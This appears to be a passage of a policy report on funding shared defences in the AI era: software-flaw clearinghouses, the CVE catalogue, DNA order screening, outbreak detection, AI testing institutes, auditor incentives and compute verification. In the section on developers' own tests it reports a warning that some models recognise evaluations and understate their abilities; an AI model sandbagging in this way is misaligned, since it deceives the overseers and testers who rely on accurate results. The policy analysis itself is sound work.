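Other groups have started projects similar to Akrites. Poireault counts five industry projects announced within about two months, including IBM and Red Hat's Project Lightwell. The closest to Akrites is Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies led by the security firm Chainguard. Like Akrites, it combines duplicate reports and passes them to maintainers in batches. By late June, it had processed over 20,000 findings and developed more than 2,000 patches across 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026).

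Unlike Akrites, Athena plans to rebuild the affected software in a hardened version before the flaw is disclosed. Users who get this version are protected sooner, but an attacker who gets it can compare it with the ordinary version and work out the flaw. Distributing it more widely therefore makes the flaw less secret.

The US government has its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which the White House launched in July. It covers open-source software and American critical infrastructure, and it should involve the Treasury, the Department of Defense and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), along with private companies. The government can reach power grid operators and banks that an industry group might not. However, the White House said Gold Eagle would use existing government authority and resources, which suggests that the agencies have to staff it from their current budgets.

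These bodies can easily repeat one another's work. Suppose a library has 100 flaws, and three clearinghouses search it independently, each finding half of them. Together they would find about 88 different flaws, compared with 50 for one alone, so the extra searching is useful. But if they do not compare their lists, the maintainers will receive 150 reports, about 62 of them useless duplicates. In practice, the extra searching would find fewer new flaws than this, because clearinghouses that use the same AI models will tend to find the same ones.

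Akrites' founders made this argument against the old system, in which separate teams filed repeated reports and sometimes shipped conflicting patches. Having several groups, each meant to be the single point of contact, recreates the problem on a smaller scale. Overlapping membership should help, since Chainguard leads Athena and is also a founding member of Akrites. Akrites also plans to release its platform for anyone to use, which would help the others exchange reports in the same format.

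If all these groups merged, their single store of unpatched flaws would be a major target for spies and thieves. Maintainers outside the United States may also not want to send details of flaws in their code to a body that includes the Department of Defense, which might want to use a flaw before reporting it. A sensible division of work would let several groups search for flaws and write patches, while one agreed coordinator for each project handles all contact with its maintainers. The coordinators would need to tell one another only which part of the code is under repair.

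### The catalogue of known flaws

Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue has given each publicly known flaw a number that software makers, security tools and governments can all use to identify it. Anyone can use the numbers for free, which makes the catalogue close to a pure public good. MITRE, an American non-profit, has run it under contract to the US government.

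In April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE program, the public catalogue of known software flaws, was about to expire and that it had no replacement. CISA extended the contract at the last moment, for 11 months. If the money had stopped, old records would have remained available, but the central coordination of new ones would have been at risk. Security products around the world depended on that coordination, and most of the companies selling them paid nothing towards the contract.

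The scare prompted some members of the catalogue's board to announce a CVE Foundation, which would seek money from several sources. The European Union opened its own vulnerability database the following month. In September 2025, CISA argued that the catalogue should remain publicly supported, and said it would continue as sponsor while looking for ways to diversify the funding. The extension ran until March 2026, and the catalogue has continued since then. Hackaday reports that by October, flaws in Microsoft's software alone had received more than 4,000 catalogue numbers that year.

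Funding from more sources would protect the catalogue from one agency's budget cuts, but the software companies with the most money to contribute are also the ones whose defects it records. Contributions from several governments, overseen by a board that no funder controls, would be safer than replacing one public sponsor with a few private ones. The system is valuable because everyone uses the same number for each flaw, so a second catalogue that numbered the flaws differently would be a poor backup.

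### Two larger proposals

The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, has published two proposals for doing this work on a larger scale. One of them, Operation Patchlight, would use advanced AI to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. Glasswing, Daybreak and Gold Eagle have since taken up much of that idea. Its premise still holds, but the experience of 2026 suggests that new money would do more by paying engineers to write patches and help small organisations install them than by finding more flaws. At the price OpenAI paid in its Linux run, another $1 million could pay to find and confirm well over a thousand flaws, but each would have to wait for a patch.

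The Great Refactor aims to prevent flaws instead of repairing them one at a time. Much of the world's basic software is written in C and C++, languages in which a programmer's mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite the computer's memory. Rust rules out most such mistakes. The proposal would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust by 2030, for about $100 million.

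Removing a whole class of flaws would shorten every queue at once. The PHP and Brotli flaws of October 2026 both involved memory corruption, which the project is meant to eliminate. Like a single fix, a translated library is a best-shot good.

The budget is $1 per line, though, and translation may cost less than the rest of the work. A translated library is in effect one very large patch, and the evidence on patches suggests that AI will sometimes change the software's behavior unintentionally. Maintainers who know only C would have to learn Rust or hand over their project. If they refused, there would be two versions to maintain.

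Rust also doesn't prevent many other flaws. The reports that pancake received included ways to bypass a login and inject commands, and Anthropic's models have found a previously unknown bug in the Rust compiler. The proposal makes most sense for small, stable libraries with thorough tests, such as those that decompress data. The Linux kernel would be a bad place to start because it has more than 40 million lines and changes constantly. A trial on a few small, stable libraries would show the cost per line, including review, before anyone commits the full $100 million.

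### Who should know first

Until a fix is public, knowledge of a flaw is a club good, and someone has to choose who receives it. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI proposed after the PHP response. Under the plan, maintainers and researchers would first confirm the flaw and build a fix. Selected organisations would then get early access, followed by government agencies and later by more software distributors and operators. After the release, the responders would publish guidance and help people install the fix.

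The plan's criteria for early notice are an organisation's protective role, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep a secret. The maintainers make the final decision. The protective role should count most. Suppose a leak before the fix would cause $1 billion in damage across all websites, and the chance of a leak is 10%, so the expected loss is $100 million. Telling one more organisation raises the chance to 11% and the expected loss to $110 million.

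| Who gets early notice | Damage if the flaw leaks | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody else | $1,000 million | $100 million |
| A firewall provider that shields a fifth of all websites | $800 million | $88 million |
| A bank that can protect only itself, saving $2 million | $998 million | $109.8 million |

Telling the firewall provider lowers society's loss by $12 million, while telling the bank raises it by nearly $10 million. The bank itself is better off, but everyone else bears the added risk of a leak. Large size alone is therefore a poor reason to give an organization early notice, as is a membership fee. The attempted attack four days before the PHP release shows that the risk is real, though nobody has established that a leak caused the attempt.

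Akrites lets only the people working on a case see it, which fits this reasoning as long as the donated engineers do not tell their employers what they learn. Giving higher membership tiers earlier warnings would help Akrites recruit paying members but put outsiders in more danger. It could offer other rewards that do not add to this danger, such as training for members' staff or a say in which projects get help first.

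When early access to AI models is restricted, outsiders still get any fixes that result. The restriction also hinders attackers. Hacktron found that frontier models could adapt the PHP attack to a new target in hours, while the open models it tested failed. But access is of little use to an organisation that cannot fix the flaws it finds. Chainguard's security chief told Poireault that banks had brought the company flaws they had found with frontier models but were not equipped to fix. The maintainers who could fix them may lack the same tools, so programmes such as OSS Scanner and OpenAI's $1 billion of subsidised access matter more for protecting the public than another large company's place in Glasswing. Early access could require users to report any flaws they find in shared code to its maintainers, with a tested patch.

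Small organisations will mostly still learn about a flaw on the same day as attackers. Automatic installation and a shorter list of urgent updates would help them more than a place on a confidential mailing list. OpenAI has sketched a more drastic system that would permanently scan the whole internet and either warn the owners of vulnerable systems or patch the systems directly. It also asks whether governments or operators should be allowed to use a flaw to get back into systems that they own or manage but can no longer control. Warning owners is much easier to defend than patching their systems remotely, because patches often cause regressions, and a remote repair could stop a hospital's equipment from working when nobody there knows that anything has changed.

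## Detecting and blocking biological threats

A vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop, test and manufacture, whereas software maintainers can sometimes fix a flaw within days of hearing about it. Until a vaccine is ready, protection has to come from what Zaremba calls prevention, detection and defence. Prevention keeps dangerous material from people who would misuse it, detection finds an outbreak early, and defence relies on equipment and drugs that are ready before the pathogen is known. How much AI increases the need for these measures is disputed.

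### Whether AI makes an attack easier

AI models do very well on written biology tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. These tests do not show whether a beginner with an AI model could do the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Both groups worked without guidance for eight weeks on five tasks, three of which formed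 the core of the process for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

| | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core completion that the team assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
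| Core completion that outside forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |

AI gave no measurable help with the core sequence, and both groups did far worse than expected. But with only nine successes in total, the trial couldn't measure the effect precisely. The trial's own report, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with success rates this low would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

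Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The trial is therefore good evidence that those models didn't have an enormous effect, but weak evidence against a modest one.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching somebody work teaches things that written advice does not. Bad advice was another obstacle. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, a later analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, found that the models frequently gave incorrect answers. The result may therefore not apply to newer models, which would presumably make fewer mistakes even if they still couldn't teach manual skill.

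The models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks. Fist and colleagues note that frontier models have since improved on every biology benchmark, including those meant to measure practical laboratory knowledge. Scale Labs found that on biosecurity tasks done at a computer, novices with AI consistently beat novices with only internet search, and beat trained experts on several of the tasks. But AI already did well on computer-based tests before Hong's trial, so these results don't settle how much newer models would help beginners in a laboratory.

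AI developers treat biological risks from AI as serious. Zaremba warns on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation that AI could make it easier to design harmful pathogens. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* notes that AI laboratories have also called for biosecurity measures beyond securing their own models.

OpenAI's work suggests that manual skill may become less of an obstacle. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, OpenAI worked with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to link GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where they tried out over 36,000 reaction mixtures. The tests cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and few novices have access to an automated one.

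### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. The supplier's software compares each order with known "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, staff can look into what the sequence does and why the customer wants it. The supplier also checks who the customer is, because a sequence that makes sense for a vaccine researcher may be alarming in an order from an unknown buyer.

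Screening is a weakest-link good, so the small suppliers that can least afford it matter as much as the large ones. IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, offers them the Common Mechanism, a free, open-source screening tool. Tessa Alexanian spent several years building the tool and promoting it around the world before she took over the DNA security programme at Sentinel Bio, another biosecurity non-profit (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

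Even with free screening software, suppliers must pay staff to follow up flagged orders and check customers. The software also needs upkeep. In October 2025, researchers reported a gap in it, after screening companies had released fixes. Hindustan Times argues that somebody must fund such updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers use them.

The US government issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010 and revised it in 2023. An executive order then made screening a condition of federal research funding. Another order reversed this in mid-2025 and left the future of screening uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

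The White House issued a new policy on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal funding for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what a supplier must do to qualify:

- Screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has verified.
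- Verify its customers' identities.
- Report flagged orders.
- Keep records for at least eight years.

Benchtop machines must not run any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will test screening tools and suppliers instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

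The federal screening policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only these customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, therefore wants Congress to pass a law covering every supplier that sells in the United States. NTI also notes that a future administration can revise the policy, and that NIST's duties depend on available funding.

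Congress has two such bills before it. The Senate version, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene-synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). Major American suppliers support a rule for the whole market, which is understandable because careful companies now compete with others that skip the checks. But large suppliers could also gain if the rules proved too expensive for smaller competitors. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own interests, among the policy's challenges. Free screening tools reduce this danger by lowering the cost of complying.

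The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives, while Australia had no screening requirement when Gandhi and colleagues assessed its preparedness. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to American customers. The rules would give no incentive to suppliers that don't need the American market.

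By 2030, Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and each of those caught 90% of dangerous orders, a supplier picked at random would flag a dangerous order 72% of the time. If a buyer tried three suppliers, at least one would flag the order about 98% of the time.

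If a supplier merely refuses a flagged order, the buyer can go elsewhere, but if suppliers report flagged orders, each further attempt adds to the buyer's risk of arrest. Monrad and colleagues therefore want better ways to pass warnings to the police. They also want to keep outsiders from learning which suppliers might let an order through.

Even supporters of screening are unsure how long it will work. Monrad and colleagues say they would give it lower priority if technical change made it much less effective. They also think benchtop machines must be secured but, as far as they can tell, nobody works on this full-time.

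### Finding an outbreak early

Most laboratory tests look for a particular pathogen. A PCR test uses probes that attach only to genetic material chosen in advance, so it can miss a new virus. Metagenomic sequencing covers all the DNA and RNA in a sample. The laboratory breaks this material into short fragments, reads them, and compares them with databases of known organisms. Fragments that don't match anything may come from a new pathogen, though most will be harmless.

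Grimm describes how AI could sort through the billions of genetic fragments that a detection system would read each day. A model trained on months of earlier samples would pick out a few hundred unusual ones. Another model would predict the shape of the proteins they encode, and an AI agent would investigate further. If a protein closely resembled the one that influenza viruses use to infect cells, for example, the agent would pass the finding to a human expert, even if the genetic sequence matched no known virus.

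Samples can come from wastewater or from travellers. Wastewater carries material from people who never see a doctor, but it also contains huge amounts of genetic material from bacteria and human cells. One sewer system may serve hundreds of thousands of people, so detecting a pathogen in it may not show where the infected people live. Nasal swabs from travellers contain more of a respiratory virus, and Grimm expects that laboratories could go from swab to data within 24 hours, compared with 48 for wastewater.

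By January 2026, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had tested more than a million volunteers through its traveller programme (CDC, 2026). In late 2021, the programme identified two subvariants of the Omicron coronavirus six weeks before they were reported globally (Friedman, Morfino and Ernst). It was already looking for coronaviruses, though, so this success is better evidence of its speed than of its ability to find something unknown.

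Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially at first. If cases double every D days, detecting an outbreak when it is k times smaller gains

days gained = D × log₂(k)

If cases double every 4 days, detecting an outbreak at a tenth of the size gains 3.32 doublings, or about 13 days, but each day of delay reduces that gain by a day.

| Time from taking the sample to acting on it | Growth in cases meanwhile |
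| --- | --- |
| 2 days | 1.4 times |
| 7 days | 3.4 times |
| 14 days | 11.3 times |

An early warning would lose its whole advantage if officials spent two weeks debating what it meant. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) gives the example of a genetic sequence that turns up in wastewater from three large cities and differs by 15% from known influenza strains. The centre wants governments to work out decision rules and response plans while they build the detection technology, because otherwise they may end up with "an expensive data generator".

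The United States already has a large sampling network, but its funding is shrinking. The figures below come from *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026).

| Fiscal year | Federal funding for genomic surveillance |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 to 2025 | About $360 million a year |
| 2026 | About $155 million |
| 2027, requested by the president | $70 million |

At its earlier level, the money paid for about 1,500 sampling sites covering 45% of the population, and most of it came from emergency funds. The Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* reports that Congress has never given the national wastewater system dedicated, non-emergency funding. In a letter published by AIBS, health and environmental groups asked for at least $120 million for that system alone in 2027. Adalja and colleagues want to restore the full $360 million.

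Most existing programmes use PCR, so they detect only the pathogens they test for. Grimm proposes that the CDC spend $80 million a year on metagenomic sequencing, and Fist and colleagues recommend the same amount.

| What the CDC would sequence | Annual cost | What it should detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports | $44 million | A new respiratory pathogen before it has infected 0.015% of air travellers |
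| Wastewater from aircraft at six airports | $10 million | Other kinds of pathogen before they have infected 0.04% of travellers |
| Samples from patients with respiratory illness who test negative for known pathogens | $26 million | Pathogens that make people ill soon after infection |

These thresholds come partly from simulations, so real performance could be worse. An outbreak that doubles every 4 days would grow from 0.015% to 0.04% in less than six days, but swab and wastewater testing would detect partly different pathogens.

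The proposal would cost more than the entire 2027 request for genomic surveillance, and it depends on samples that existing programmes collect, so it would make little sense to add sequencing while cutting sample collection. A Houston programme may offer a cheaper way to cover more places, since it can run a metagenomic wastewater test for as little as $500. Adalja and colleagues calculate that testing 1,000 sewer systems twice a week at that price would cost $52 million a year. Nobody yet knows whether other cities could match Houston's costs.

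Some weaknesses come from poor data sharing, which more money would not fix. Airport programmes don't always pass their results to the nearest city, and federal agencies often fail to share data. Grimm wants the CDC to publish its sequences within 24 hours, much as the US government publishes weather-radar data. Researchers in any country could then search them, which would make the data a global public good. Laboratories would first have to remove human genetic material, since metagenomic sequencing picks that up too.

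### Equipment and drugs for an unknown pathogen

A warning is useful only if people can act on it. Fist and colleagues recommend respirator stockpiles, cleaner indoor air, standby factories and drugs that work against many viruses. The evidence for some of these measures is much stronger than for others.

The case for respirators is the simplest because their filters work whatever the pathogen is. An N95 filter must stop at least 95% of test particles in the laboratory. Protection in practice is lower because people wear respirators that fit badly or take them off to eat, and hospital trials comparing respirators with surgical masks have had mixed results. Still, workers in essential services can use stockpiled respirators on the first day of an outbreak, before there is a vaccine or even a test.

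Air cleaning requires less effort from the people it protects. Far-UVC lamps emit a type of ultraviolet light that can inactivate airborne microbes while people are in the room, and glycol vapours can do the same chemically. Both work in laboratory tests, but it's less clear how many infections they would prevent in a normal building, since people also infect one another elsewhere. Fist and colleagues want the US health department to fund large trials and use the evidence to update the building standard for controlling airborne infection. They also want incentives for building owners to buy the equipment, though it would be sensible to wait for the first trial results before subsidising it widely.

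Companies developed Covid-19 vaccines in under a year, but doses were scarce for months afterwards. The US government had paid for reserve capacity at a Baltimore factory owned by Emergent BioSolutions, but in 2021 the factory contaminated millions of doses, which had to be thrown away. Reserve factories need staff who keep up their skills through regular production work, which is why Fist and colleagues call for "warm-base" capacity.

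The evidence for broad-spectrum drugs is weaker. Researchers had tested the antiviral remdesivir against Ebola before Covid-19 appeared, so it was available early in the pandemic. It helped some hospital patients recover sooner, but it was far from a cure. No existing drug works against all viruses, and companies have little reason to develop drugs for diseases that may never appear. Fist and colleagues suggest that the government promise in advance to buy such drugs.

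Imperfect measures can be powerful when combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each infected person infects two others, that air cleaning prevents 30% of transmission and that respirators prevent 40%.

| Measures in use | People infected by each case | New cases in the tenth round of infection, starting from one case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 1,024 |
| Air cleaning | 1.4 | 29 |
| Respirators | 1.2 | 6 |
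| Both | 0.84 | 0.2 |

The outbreak keeps growing with either measure alone but dies out with both. The example assumes that everyone adopts the measures from the start and keeps using them. In practice, a building owner who installs air cleaning pays the full cost, while some of the benefit goes to people who never enter the building but would have caught the disease from someone who did. This is a reason to subsidize air cleaning if the trials succeed.

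### Use against natural outbreaks

Screening DNA orders helps only against pathogens that people make, so its value depends heavily on how likely an attack or a laboratory accident is. Early warning, air cleaning and stockpiles also work against diseases that arise naturally, so they would be worthwhile even if AI gave attackers little help.

Some evidence of this wider benefit already exists. Wastewater tests in Houston found measles before doctors reported any cases. According to Adalja and colleagues, wastewater tests also gave an early signal of the spread of H5N1 bird flu during the outbreak in American dairy herds, before anyone knew how many people had been exposed.

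Routine benefits also reduce how much a system must save in rare disasters to justify its cost. Suppose a warning network costs $80 million a year and saves $50 million a year by catching ordinary outbreaks sooner. It then needs to save only $30 million a year in pandemic losses to break even. If there were a 1% chance each year of a pandemic costing $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $10 billion a year, and the network would have to reduce it by 0.3%.

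Routine monitoring and the detection of new threats can still require different tests. A local health department will usually prefer a cheap PCR test for measles, which cannot find an unknown virus, while a national biodefence agency cares more about finding unknown viruses. Adalja and colleagues want routine monitoring to be the base of the system because the same staff, laboratories and reporting channels can then respond to a new threat. Local health departments are unlikely to also pay for metagenomic sequencing, which can detect unknown viruses, so the federal government is a natural choice to cover the extra cost.

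### Whether attackers have the advantage

Fist and colleagues argue that biology favours the attacker because attacks are cheaper and faster than the defences against them, and because AI helps attackers more. Attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can provide. Defenders are held back more by a lack of factories and other physical infrastructure, which AI can't supply as easily.

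The anthrax letters of 2001 show that a biological attack that infects few people can still require a large and expensive response. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, but 32,000 people had to take preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million, Hindustan Times reports. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so a contagious pathogen could do far more damage.

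However, a defence is worth buying if it costs less than the harm it prevents, even if it costs more than the attack. Cities benefit from fire brigades, for example, even though a brigade costs much more than a box of matches. Societies also have far more money than most attackers. The cost comparison would matter more if attackers could strike repeatedly and make defenders pay for a new defence each time. This is a concern with vaccines designed for a single virus, but less of a concern with air cleaning or respirators, which can protect against many pathogens without a new design for each.

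Attackers also need more than information. In Hong's trial, about 94% of the novices failed to complete the core tasks, even though they were given a fully equipped laboratory and the materials. DNA screening adds another physical obstacle. This argument is weaker for a state or a well-funded group that already has skilled staff and equipment, and it will weaken if automated laboratories become easy to use.

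AI also helps defenders, for example by searching sequencing data for unfamiliar pathogens, but it can't by itself produce a stockpile of respirators. The attacker's most durable advantage is therefore probably time, because an attacker can choose when to act, while defenders may need years to build factories, test air-cleaning equipment and set up a warning network. Defenders can reduce that advantage by doing this work in advance. Even then, early warning would do little for the first people infected, because the network detects an outbreak only after it has begun.

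## Independent testing, verification and emergency response

To prepare for an attack or an accident, defenders need to know what AI models can do, and the companies that build the models hold much of that knowledge. Britain and the United States have public institutes that test models, though the American one is small. Three other pieces of infrastructure are still mostly proposals: shared hardware for developing ways to check how AI chips are used, common ways of identifying AI agents, and a registry of emergency plans.

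### Why a developer's own tests are not enough

A published finding that a new model can break into hospital networks is a public good, because every hospital can act on it. The developer is well placed to test for this, because it knows the model best and has plenty of computing power. But it pays the whole cost, gets only part of the benefit and may lose customers if the result is bad, so it has reason to test too little and to publish selectively.

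Selective publication makes good results less believable too. Suppose one in ten new models has a dangerous flaw, and a test finds 80% of these flaws without raising false alarms. A model that passes has about a 2% chance of being flawed. If developers run the test themselves and report only half of the flaws they find, a model with a clean report has about a 6% chance of being flawed. This also hurts honest developers, because outsiders cannot tell their clean reports from the others.

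Fist and colleagues note that companies disclose most information about how far they have automated their own AI research voluntarily or not at all. OpenAI was more open in 2020, when it published details of GPT-3's design, training and data. Fist and colleagues want companies to be that open again, but would legally require them to disclose only information about managing risks.

An outsider who can use only the public version of a model may also learn little about it. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) warns that some models can recognise a test and may understate their abilities during it. Its research priorities, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to draw up, include tests that still work on such models and secure access for independent testers.

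### The British and American institutes

Britain's AISI tests leading models and publishes research that anyone can use, such as measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none from its American counterpart, CAISI.

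CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the proposals to enlarge it use the old name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it tests models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, looks for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It is also charged with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which fits awkwardly with neutral testing.

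Agreements that NIST announced in May 2026 give CAISI access to models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST's CAISI signs agreements regarding frontier AI national security testing*. Neither CAISI nor AISI has direct regulatory power over developers.

Published comparisons of CAISI's and AISI's budgets differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The two ratios are consistent if Transformer counted a loan to CAISI from a federal technology fund. The loan brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress. AISI would then have $80 million to $90 million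 a year.

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year, though he told a July hearing that CAISI would need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger body with its own high-security computers.

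| | Annual funding |
| --- | --- |
| CAISI, money from Congress for 2026 | $10 million |
| CAISI, including the loan | About $15 million |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million |
| The president's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| Institute for Progress proposal | $84 million |
| AISI, estimated from the two comparisons | $80 million to $90 million |
| Federation of American Scientists proposal | $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up |

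The Institute for Progress reached $84 million by listing the tasks that the government has given CAISI and costing each one. Fist and colleagues add that the plan involves 184 staff, which is consistent with that total. At the institute's estimate of about $350,000 per person, including overheads such as benefits, they would cost $64.4 million. The institute adds 10% for other overheads, then 10% of the new total for outside contracts and 8% for computing, which gives $83.6 million.

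The largest share, $24.6 million, would pay for developing tests and standards. Running the tests and monitoring the field would cost $13.7 million. The estimate of about $5.7 million for computing looks low, because OpenAI may have used chip time worth more than that just to investigate the July break-in.

The institute also costed a $26 million version, which could run basic tests but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. The president's request, which the administration prepared before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out, is close to this amount. The institute calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain's spending on AISI as a share of the government budget. That comparison is a poor guide, because testing a model costs no more in a country with a larger government.

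More money would not solve CAISI's other problems. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. In June, Transformer reports, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI still published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, so the halt can't have been complete. But if CAISI may report only on foreign models, the public learns nothing from its tests of the American models that most Americans use. As of 30 September, the team that assesses frontier models was not hiring (NIST, 2026).

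Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others expect closer ties to bring CAISI more influence and money. More influence would matter because, according to Transformer, CAISI's tests had little effect on the government's decision to restrict Mythos and Fable. AISI's example suggests that a testing institute can have both influence and independence, since its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI and it still publishes. A legal right to publish would protect CAISI's independence better than distance from the White House.

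### Independence from the tested company

Public testers still need the developer's cooperation. A developer that dislikes an institute's findings can offer less access next time, and a voluntary agreement gives the institute little recourse.

Private auditors may depend on the developer for income as well. An auditor that expects $2 million a year from a developer for the next five years risks losing $10 million by writing a damning report. If the authorities catch half of all dishonest reports, the penalty for writing one would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh the potential loss.

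State governments have begun to get involved in auditing. Illinois has an audit law, and California has an auditor registry. Developers cannot simply refuse an audit that the law requires, and a registry can show outsiders which auditors are qualified. Neither measure by itself removes an auditor's incentive to be lenient to win repeat business. If a public body assigned auditors from the registry and charged developers for the audits, developers could not reward lenient auditors with more work.

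In September 2026, leading AI companies signed an accord with the White House to work with "independent auditors". The auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. This test is narrow, because a model that finds software flaws as its designers intended can still help criminals break into a hospital's computers. The accord is also voluntary, and ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

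Anthropic went further the same month and pledged to host embedded evaluators, who work inside the company instead of visiting when a product is ready. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the pledge, as ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Embedded evaluators could see research and internal testing, where the July break-in began, but they could also come to depend on their hosts. The pledges will therefore be more useful if someone other than the company chooses and pays the evaluators, and if the evaluators can report a danger without asking permission.

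Fist and colleagues want CAISI to place its own staff inside AI companies, which would at least keep the evaluators on the public payroll. The Institute for Progress also supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could help fund CAISI's partnerships and fellowships. Congress would fund CAISI's core work. This division is worth keeping because companies should not be able to influence their own tests by donating.

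### Verifying how computing power is used

Two governments might each be willing to limit the most dangerous AI research if the other did the same, but relying on the other's promise is too risky. Verification would let each check what the other's AI chips are doing without learning its secrets. Governments could then ban a few dangerous activities and leave the rest alone. Fist and colleagues warn that without verification, an agreement to slow the riskiest work might require large-scale inspections or the closure of whole data centres. Companies that distrust one another could use the same tools.

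Some AI chips can already report securely on the code they run, although these reports could be much better. Other ideas include measuring a data centre's power use to infer what kind of work it is doing, and checking random samples of its computations. Sampling could catch large violations without inspecting everything. If inspectors check 1% of jobs at random, someone who runs 100 forbidden jobs has a 63% chance of getting caught, and someone who runs 300 has a 95% chance. But sampling covers only chips that inspectors know about, so Fist and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies will have to look for undeclared data centres.

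No verification technology is mature, and Fist and colleagues estimate that barely 50 people worldwide work on verification. A workshop in May 2026 drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), but it covered ways of producing evidence about AI systems in general. Verification technology is too far from commercial use for companies to develop it alone, and rivals could free ride on any company that did.

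Fist and colleagues propose an AI Verification Consortium to organise the work. CAISI and industry would lead it together, and governments, companies and charities would coordinate their funding. The consortium would decide what needs checking and by when, give grants, set up shared test hardware, run prize competitions, and eventually commission a data centre where outsiders could verify the computing work. It doesn't exist yet, and CAISI's present budget could not support much of it. A good cluster of chips for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars.

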